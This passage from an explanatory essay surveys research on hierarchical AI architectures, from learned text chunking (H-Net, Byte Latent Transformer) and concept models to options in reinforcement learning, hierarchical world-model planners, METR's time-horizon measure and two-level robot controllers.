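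| One learned level | 1.3 billion | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| Two learned levels | 1.6 billion | 0.715 | 58.2% |

A model with one learned level performed about as well as one with a good tokeniser, and no better than one that cut the text at spaces. The clear gain came from adding a second level. Moving from the smaller tokenised transformer to the larger one took 64% more computation per byte and lowered the loss by 0.026. The two-level model's advantage at the smaller budget was half that reduction, equivalent to roughly 30% more computation. In practice this saving may disappear for now, because with current software H-Net can take up to twice as long to train as an ordinary model.

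The extra parameters may explain part of the gain. To test this, Hwang and colleagues trained a byte-level mixture-of-experts model with about as many parameters as the two-level H-Net and the same computation, and it did far worse. But that model had no tokeniser either, so the comparison doesn't show how well a tokenised transformer would do with the extra parameters.

At the larger budget, the two-level model overtook the tokenised transformer after 30 billion bytes of text, and its lead then widened. This suggests that its advantage grows with data, but each model's size was fixed. Hwang and colleagues lacked the resources to fit a scaling law, and two model sizes are too few to tell whether the two-level model has a better scaling exponent or only a better constant.

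Gains were larger on data with no spaces between units. On Chinese text, two levels lowered the loss from 0.740 to 0.703. On DNA, a one-level H-Net needed about 3.6 times less data than a flat model to reach the same loss, though it had more than twice the parameters. In Goomba Lab's blog post *H-Nets*, the developers say they expect the approach to be most useful for such data. *dnaHNet* applies it to the genomes of bacteria and other prokaryotes and reports better scaling than StripedHyena2, a leading architecture for genomic data. On computer code, however, cutting at spaces did as well as two learned levels.

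These levels are low in the hierarchy. The one-level model mostly starts chunks at spaces, and the second level sometimes joins words into groups such as "the backbone" or "such as". These chunks may not even be linguistic units. The anonymous *H-Net dynamic-chunking pilot models* reports that learned chunks matched the meaningful parts of words no better than random chunks did, although its models had only about 20 million parameters. Nobody has shown an H-Net forming clauses or paragraphs, and Hwang and colleagues did not try a third level.

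### Whether chunks become more valuable at scale

The largest test of learned chunking so far used a related design, the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT). It also has an encoder, a main network that works on chunks, and a decoder, but it starts a chunk wherever the next byte is hard to predict. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 BLT models and 320 models with ordinary tokenisers, with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

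The fitted exponent was 0.206 for BLT and 0.181 for the tokenised models. If those figures were exact, ten times the computation would cut BLT's loss above the floor to 62% of its old value and the tokenised models' to 66%. But the 95% confidence interval for the tokenised exponent runs from 0.135 to 0.226, which includes BLT's entire interval, so even with 1,308 models the study doesn't show whether built-in chunking changes the exponent.

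Its result on chunk length is firmer. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the average chunk length with the lowest loss fell slightly as the compute budget grew, from 3.69 bytes at 10^20 operations to 3.33 bytes at 2 × 10^21. The opposite would be expected if larger units mattered more at scale. One reason for the decrease may be that shorter chunks give the model more steps in which to compute. The test also allowed only one level of chunks, so a model could have longer units only by giving up shorter ones. A second level, as in H-Net, avoids that trade-off.

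Byte models, which have no tokeniser, seem to catch up with tokenised models as they grow. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that byte models needed 7.9 times as much computation as tokenised models to reach a loss of 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. If the trend continues, the gap would close at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a larger budget than any in the experiments.

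In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that when a byte transformer copied a string of words with the spaces removed, its middle layers repeatedly attended to a few positions near the ends of the original words. They then averaged the vectors within each chunk of about four bytes, so that seven of the 28 layers could work only with chunks. The model's scores hardly changed, even without retraining. Those later layers had apparently already been working with units larger than a letter.

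This is evidence that a flat network can form its own local levels, but the training method helped. For the first 30% of training, the model read and predicted bytes in groups of four, and it also received learned vectors for common byte sequences. Both methods build in a preference for grouping neighbouring bytes.

In the same comparison, the byte transformer beat the tokenised one when they had equal parameters but lost when they used equal computation. Running the tokenised model's layers four times closed most of the gap at equal parameters, so the byte model's advantage came largely from more computation on the same text. The byte model kept a clear lead on tasks that involve individual letters. With three billion parameters, it scored 99.9% on a test of word manipulation, against 80.8% for the tokenised model.

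### Predicting sentences and concepts

Meta's Large Concept Model, from December 2024, has a much higher built-in level, the sentence. SONAR, a separate encoder pretrained on many languages, turns each sentence into one vector. The model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder turns the predicted vector into words. The model processes a page of 30 sentences in 30 steps instead of several hundred.

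The main gain was in summarising text in many languages. The developers reported that the model did this without training on the task in those languages, and did it better than language models of the same size. This gain may have little to do with the sentence level, because SONAR gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. An ordinary model with an equally multilingual input might show the same benefit.

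The main loss was in precision. Like LeCun's pixel predictor, a model that outputs one vector tends to average the possible continuations. If a story could continue with "she took the train" or "she stayed at home", the average of the two vectors may not represent any sensible sentence. The developers therefore turned to diffusion, the method behind many image generators, which samples one possible continuation. The summaries were still less fluent than those of comparable language models. The model also uses one unit for each sentence, whether it is "Yes." or 60 words long.

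Later designs let the model learn its units. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) describes two. Dynamic Large Concept Models find boundaries between stretches of tokens, compress each stretch into a "concept" and do more of their computation on the concepts. ConceptMoE does something similar with a mixture-of-experts network, which makes it easier to match its computation to that of a token-level model.

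The gains can be small. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) introduces ConceptLM, which also predicts the next concept. Adding two concept layers raised its average benchmark score by 0.2 points, adding six raised it by 0.8, and adding ten by only 0.2. Its advantage in loss grew as the training passages lengthened from 512 to 2,048 tokens, as expected if concepts help to keep track of distant text. But 2,048 tokens is only a few pages, so this is little evidence that concepts help with plots or long arguments.

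### How rankings change with size

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, for *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, an early attempt to compare designs across sizes. They fitted a line to each architecture's performance against its computation. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54. The Universal Transformer, which repeats its layers, had a slope of 0.50, and the Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, had 0.25.

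The Evolved Transformer, an architecture designed by automated search, scored slightly higher than the transformer at the smallest size but lower at the largest. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, its smallest version scored 57.1 to the transformer's 56.9, and its largest scored 78.3 to the transformer's 81.5.

The entry closest to a built-in hierarchy was the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the sequence as it moves up through the encoder. Its slope was 0.47, and it fell further behind on SuperGLUE as it grew:

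| Size | Ordinary transformer | Funnel Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million parameters | 56.9 | 49.4 |
| 2.9 billion parameters | 81.5 | 68.0 |

The largest Funnel model used less computation than the largest transformer, but this doesn't explain the gap, because a transformer with 738 million parameters used even less and scored 78.3. However, the Funnel design shortens the text at fixed intervals, regardless of the words. Hwang and colleagues found that fixed intervals work poorly for H-Net too, so the result is stronger evidence against fixed blocks than against levels in general. Tay and colleagues also used a training setup close to the one for an existing transformer, which may not have suited the other designs.

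Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether architecture can change the scaling exponent. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that it generally can't, because the exponents are fixed by features common to these networks, such as the averaging of similar estimates across layers. Architecture and data would then affect only the constants, though a very different kind of network might belong to a class with better exponents.

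Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report that it can. They fitted a separate scaling recipe for each design, then calculated how much more computation a standard transformer would need to reach the same loss. At 10^20 operations the results were:

| Change to the transformer | Computation a standard transformer needs |
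|---|---|
| Rescale the running sum between blocks and add back an early layer's output | 1.25 times |
| Also increase the number of loops during training | 1.36 times |
| Also add new layers during training instead of loops | 1.55 times |

All three advantages grew with scale. A 7.4-billion-parameter model confirmed the trend for the last one, with an advantage of 1.8 times at eight times the computation used for the fits. Chen and colleagues project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10^25 operations, or about 11% more for each tenfold increase in computation. They also say the model matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the computation. But most of that difference must come from other improvements since 2020, because a modern standard transformer would need only 1.8 times as much computation as the model did.

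If this holds up, architecture can affect the exponent, but the successful changes did not add levels of abstraction, because every layer still worked on the same tokens without grouping them into larger units. More layers do not always help either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that adding a second layer to an LSTM made its exponent worse.

### Learning from 100 million words

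A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. The 30 trillion tokens in LeCun's comparison are about 300,000 times as many, if each token counts as a word. This ratio exaggerates how inefficiently large models learn, since they also learn dozens of languages and far more facts than any teenager knows. But they do seem to need much more text than a child does to learn the same skills.

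The BabyLM challenge tests how much a model can learn from a human-sized amount of text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), it began in 2023 and has one track with fewer than 100 million words and another with fewer than 10 million. Competitors look for architectures and training methods that do well on tests of grammar. The 2025 rules, which *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes, allowed a model to train on its text up to ten times and set no limit on computation, so BabyLM tests only data efficiency.

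The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model without built-in levels. It learned by filling in hidden words, and it changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in words with predicting the next one, or borrowed methods from diffusion. These changes affect the training task rather than how the model divides up a sentence. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 challenge adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. An advantage for syntax would be more convincing if it appeared in all three languages.

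Some competitors have built hierarchy into their models. For the first challenge, Omar Momen, David Arps and Laura Kallmeyer used StructFormer, a transformer that infers a tree for each sentence and guides attention with it. It improved results on some of the 39 tasks but did not consistently beat the organisers' standard model. One entry can't rule out a benefit, since the inferred trees may have been wrong. In McCoy's experiments on forming questions, a tree-shaped network needed the correct trees to learn the hierarchical rule.

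### Whether missing levels explain the need for data

BabyLM is stronger evidence that models need too much data than that they need it because they lack hierarchy. Children also see what people are talking about, ask questions and get answers, and have brains shaped by evolution. Any of these could account for part of the difference in how much data children and models need. The successful changes to masking suggest that the choice of training task accounts for some of it too.

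Chen and colleagues also found a saving without built-in levels. They trained models on 100 million tokens ten times over, much as in BabyLM, and those with more loops overfitted less. An ordinary transformer, even with tuned regularisation, needed 2.2 times the computation to reach the same loss. Looping reuses the same weights, so it adds depth without increasing the model's capacity to memorise the text. If a hierarchical model did well on scarce data, a similar effect might be the reason.

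The size of the gap is another problem for the hierarchical explanation. The largest saving in Hwang and colleagues' experiments was 3.6-fold, on DNA, which has no obvious units. Even if text allowed the same saving, the 300,000-fold difference between models and children would shrink only to about 83,000-fold. A model with levels that reach clauses, paragraphs and plans might save far more than one with levels that reach only short phrases, especially if the savings multiply from level to level as they do in the artificial grammars. Nobody has yet trained such a model on real text and measured the saving.

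## Whether long tasks need a planner with levels

An H-Net's levels go no higher than short phrases, well below a plan. Planning is an easier place to test whether levels help, because researchers can lengthen a task until a planner without levels fails, then see whether one with levels still works.

Suppose a robot can move in four directions and needs 20 correct moves to reach its charger. There are 4^20, or about 10^12, sequences of 20 moves. If the only reward comes on arrival, a robot that moves at random learns nothing until it happens to get there.

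Even then, the robot has to work out which moves were useful. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the future reward for each action in each place. In its simplest form, each estimate changes only in response to the estimate for the next place. The first successful trip therefore changes only the estimate for the last move, the second trip changes the estimates for the last two, and the reward takes about 20 trips to affect the first move.

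A robot with a world model can simulate sequences of actions instead, but the model's prediction errors accumulate. A search through thousands of simulated futures also tends to choose those whose outcomes the model overestimates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls this "optimizer-amplified model error". It argues that world models make long plans tractable by "changing the unit of planning" rather than by simulating further ahead.

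### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave this larger unit an exact definition, twenty years before Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They called it an option. It has three parts:

- a set of states in which the option can start
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of ending the option in each state

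Opening a door is an example of an option. The option can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action also counts as an option, one that always ends after one step, so a planner can mix long and short steps.

Now give the robot two options, "go to the next doorway" and "go back to the last one", and suppose each takes five moves. If the charger is at the fourth doorway, the trip takes four choices instead of 20, and there are only 2^4 = 16 sequences to consider. After an option o has run for k steps from state s and stopped in s′, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

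r + γ^k · max Q(s′, o′)

where r is the reward collected on the way, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the options available in s′. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the last option is worth 0.99^4, or 0.96, and the one before it 0.99^9, or 0.91. News of the reward now travels back five moves at a time, so it reaches the first choice after four trips.

These options would be useless by themselves if the charger were in the middle of a room. They could also keep the robot on a bad course for too long, but Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better by interrupting an option when another becomes more valuable. For instance, a driver who hears that her flight is cancelled doesn't have to continue to the airport. Their framework works with any set of options but doesn't provide a way to find a good set.

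### Why learned options tend to collapse

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, calls this problem option discovery. An algorithm has to find the start states, the policy and the stopping rule for each option. In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), Bacon, Harb and Precup learned the policies and stopping rules by gradient descent from the reward. They tested the method on a pinball game in which the agent steers a ball to a target. The agent learned a nearly optimal set of options within 40 episodes and consistently used one of them near the target.

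But options learned this way often degenerate. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes how options can shrink to a single action, or one option can run without stopping and take over the whole task. In either case, the agent is back to learning on one level. Shrinking was still a problem in November 2026, when *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) proposed penalizing the agent for switching options.

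This happens because the agent isn't penalized for stopping. If continuing with the current option is worth 5 and the best alternative is worth 6, the agent gains 1 by stopping. If the current option is the best, the agent loses nothing by stopping, because it can choose the same option again. The gradient therefore raises the probability of stopping in some states and never lowers it.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested whether option-critic had ever benefited from long options. Its best-known result is that agents reach a goal faster when they have more options. Liu and Jing trained agents on the original benchmark, a small grid of four rooms, and forced some of them to choose a new option after every move, so that no option could last. The table gives the expected number of moves to the goal, with trips cut off at 1,000:

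| Number of options | Learned stopping rule | Forced to stop after every move | Forced to stop, with random moves in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Adding options helped just as much when each lasted only one move. The problem was a lack of exploration. In many states, an option's policy committed to the first action that looked good and never tried another. Extra options helped by making it less likely that every option was stuck in the same state. That chance fell from 59% to 4% as the number of options grew. When the agents made a random move 10% of the time during training (last column), one option was enough, and adding more made performance worse.

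Similarly, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's scores came mostly from its training loop, not its two levels. But the grid study tested only one method in a small environment, so good options could still help on a long task.

### Subgoals inside a sequence model

Another approach is to look for options that a network has already learned by predicting single actions. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained models on recordings of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged "ants" that had to control every joint. The recordings did not include the agents' goals.

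A linear probe could nevertheless read the current subgoal, such as "go to blue", from the grid model's residual stream. The researchers then tested whether they could control the behaviour. For each subgoal they learned a matrix U and changed the hidden vector e near the middle of the network to

e + U·e

This made the model head for that location. Applying the matrices in the right order made it complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had not occurred in training.

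So far the researchers had supplied the subgoal labels. Next they froze the model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which had to find the subgoals itself. At each step it proposes a new code for the matrix and mixes it with the old one:

new code = β · proposal + (1 − β) · old code

When β is 0, the current behaviour continues, and when β is 1, a new one begins. The metacontroller was not given the times when the subgoals changed, but after training, β stayed near 0 and jumped to about 1 at almost exactly those times. The result has a policy and a stopping rule, like an option.

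The researchers then set tasks with a single reward for completing the whole sequence. The model had about a one-in-a-million chance of doing this by sampling one action at a time. For example, a model with an 80% chance of getting each move right would complete a 60-move task about 1.5 times in a million. If it could instead choose four subgoals from a list of eight, even random choices would succeed once in 4,096 attempts.

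Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on these tasks, but learning to choose the metacontroller's codes succeeded. Two variants of the metacontroller also failed to learn within a million episodes. One had to switch at every step, and the other, which was trained together with the underlying model, usually switched only once, at the start. These behaviors resemble the two kinds of collapse in option-critic. Long steps were necessary on these tasks, unlike in the four rooms.

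Both sides of the hierarchy dispute can cite this result. The subgoals emerged from predicting one action at a time, as defenders of scaling would expect, but the model could not use them to learn from a distant reward until researchers added a second level. The researchers also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. They designed the tasks around subgoals, and during its first stage of training the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including later steps. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because the setting was so controlled, and they have not yet tried the method on a large language model.

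### Two-level planning in world models

LeCun's proposal puts the levels in the world model, and researchers began to test this directly in 2026. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduces HWM, which adds a long-range predictor to an existing model such as V-JEPA 2. The long-range predictor takes "macro-actions", each a compressed version of a stretch of ordinary actions. HWM plans as follows:

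1. The upper planner searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted result is close to an image of the goal.
2. The first state it predicts along the way becomes the subgoal.
3. The lower planner searches for ordinary actions that lead to that subgoal.
4. The robot carries out the first of them, looks again and replans.

In a test of HWM, a real robot arm had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, given only a picture of the result. The one-level planner never succeeded. With a second level added to the same low-level model, the arm succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box. The arm often has to move away from the goal before it can get closer, for instance to fetch the cup. The one-level planner fails because it judges short sequences of actions by how closely they match the final picture, which gives those moves low scores.

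The best of three competing systems that output movements directly, without searching, reached 68% with the cup and 36% with the box. This comparison is less exact because the system received its goals in words and had far more training data.

A second level does not always help. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added one to LeWorldModel, a small world model, and kept the original model fixed. Both studies used Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position:

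| Steps between start and goal | HWM's base model, one level | HWM, two levels | LeWorldModel, one level | LeWorldModel, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% | 52.7% | 38.7% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% | 18.0% | 15.3% |

To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced the upper planner's subgoals with real states from successful recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, so the lower planner worked well when it had good subgoals. The upper planner had been exploiting errors in its own model by choosing macro-actions unlike any in the training data. These appeared to end very close to the goal but passed through states that made poor subgoals.

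When the search was kept close to macro-actions from the training data, the best success rates rose to 64.0% at 50 steps and 32.7% at 75. The 64.0% result also required the agent to make one high-level plan at the start and stick to it, which hurt performance at 75 steps. HWM also used the training data to restrict its search, and its base model was larger.

Both planners have two time scales but use the same representation of the world at both. In LeCun's design, each higher level is also supposed to discard detail. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built such a system with LeCun and trained up to four levels together on video and records of actions. Each level has its own representation and takes steps twice as long as those of the level below.

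A planner with one level got a simulated ant through a maze 18% of the time. The success rate rose to 39% with two levels and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The higher levels discarded information about the ant's legs but kept its position, because position changes slowly enough to predict far ahead. Nobody had specified which information mattered.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of longer steps from that of more abstract representations. A three-level planner that used the same representation at every level succeeded about half as often as H-JEPA. A one-level planner that received no subgoals, but used the third level's representation to measure its distance from the goal, succeeded 22% of the time. In this maze, most of the gain came from combining longer steps with more abstract representations.

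The levels were less useful elsewhere. In the tasks with objects to push or lift, the quickest and slowest changes were too similar in speed for the upper levels to discard much. The three-level planner did badly on Push-T, probably because the recordings were too short to give the upper levels enough training data.

On videos of real robots in many different rooms, the model encoded the background and left out the robot's arm, because the room is the easiest thing to predict. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to infer the action that connects one state to the next. Two levels then produced plans closer to a human operator's than one level did, but the researchers compared the plans only with recordings and have not yet run them on a robot.

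These are the clearest results so far in favour of built-in levels, because the planners with and without levels were otherwise so similar. They also partly answer LeCun's question of whether anyone could train an H-JEPA on video. But the tasks are short, and engineers still chose the number of levels and the length of each level's steps. Unlike Kobayashi's metacontroller, none of these planners learns when a subgoal should end.

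### How long a task language models can finish

Language-model agents have meanwhile taken on much longer tasks without any planner of this kind that their developers have disclosed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

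P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". For example, a model with h = 4 hours and b = 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon is not the time the model itself takes.

METR's published figures have risen quickly:

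| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The last value is only a lower bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) had doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, but only to 31 of 228. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate would fall to half.

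The shorter horizons are also uncertain. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the error at about a factor of two and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. In March, METR (2026) estimated that errors in the human task times might be inflating the best models' horizons. Correcting those errors could lower the horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

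An agent's horizon can grow without better planning. Suppose an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate. If it halves that rate, it can work twice as long before its chance of success falls to 50%, even if it plans exactly as before. METR's 2025 paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Software also suits long tasks because tests show an agent which parts of the work are finished, like the clicks in Simon's safe.

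At least in software, the horizons therefore count strongly against the prediction that language models would be limited to short tasks without a new kind of planner, but they don't show where the agents store their plans.

### Plans in text and work for other agents

Agents often write down part of their plan. A coding agent, for example, typically writes a list of subtasks, works on one, marks it as done and reads the list again. A line such as "fix the login page" may stand for hundreds of actions, so it works like an option, with the model's ordinary behaviour as the policy and passing the tests as the stopping rule. The written steps serve mainly as memory here, though they also give the model more computation, as described earlier.

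Agents can also hand a subtask to another agent. The main agent writes instructions, the second agent works on them in its own record of text, and the main agent receives only a short report. This saves space in the main agent's record, since a thousand steps might come back as one paragraph, but it works only if the report contains everything the rest of the job depends on. If the second agent changes a file format and doesn't mention it, the main agent may spend hours on code that can't read the file.

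Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to several other agents. On the company's own research test, this system scored 90.2% higher than the lead model working alone. But Anthropic also reported that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a public web-browsing test. The advantage may therefore come mostly from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work into levels. A fair test would give a single agent as many tokens as the whole system uses.

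### What GPT-6 Astra's two scores measure

ARC-AGI-3 gives a better idea of how much depends on the software around a model. The two harnesses behind GPT-6 Astra's scores differ mainly in memory: the standard one keeps only the model's own notes, while the one with OpenAI's context management preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model should reason:

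| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the second harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. On the games it solved with both, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the second harness. With the standard harness, it seems to have used much of its reasoning to work out again what it had already learned.

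As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness contains a planner with levels or gives the model subgoals, so the 99.9% result is poor evidence for built-in levels of planning. OpenAI's context management does, however, condense long conversations, replacing many steps with a shorter description.

The weights matter as well. TNW notes that people often compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, a gain of about 55 points. Changing Astra's harness adds another 36 points at maximum effort. These figures don't exactly separate the effects of the model and the harness, because the second harness might have helped a weaker model by a different amount. In July, OpenAI reported that its context management let GPT-5.6 Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official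 leaderboard had got past the first.

Other developers claim similar effects. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both models. Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.16%, and Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says the same model reached 99.95% with that harness. The 99.95% figure is self-reported, so it carries less weight than ARC Prize's tests.

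Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the remaining organisation is in the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architectures of their leading models, so Astra might be an ordinary transformer, or it might loop its layers or process information at several speeds. Outside researchers also can't see its hidden reasoning to check whether it contains plans within plans. Astra's success therefore shows what the whole system can do, but it can't be counted as evidence for an architecture without levels.

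### Robots with a slow planner and a fast controller

Robot developers have been more open, and several build systems with two levels. In its 2025 report on Helix, a system for humanoid robots, the company Figure describes a seven-billion-parameter model that interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. This model passes a vector to an 80-million-parameter network that controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Nvidia's GR00T N1, also from 2025, has a similar design, with a slow part that runs ten times a second and a fast part that runs 120 times.

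Speed is an obvious reason for this split. A model that takes more than a tenth of a second to produce each output can't correct a slipping grip in time, however well it plans. The slow part doesn't have to plan far ahead, since its output may describe only what the robot should do at that moment. So these designs are better evidence that robots need two speeds of control than that they need levels of abstraction.

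Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, is closer to a planner with levels. One model takes a request, such as sorting the rubbish, and writes out the steps in ordinary language. Another model turns each step into movements. Engineers chose the two levels, but the upper one relies on what a language model has learned about how people describe tasks.

In both Helix and GR00T N1, the developers trained the two parts together by gradient descent. They chose to have two levels and set how fast each would run, but left the rest to training, including what the vector between the levels would mean. This is roughly the compromise that LeCun proposed.
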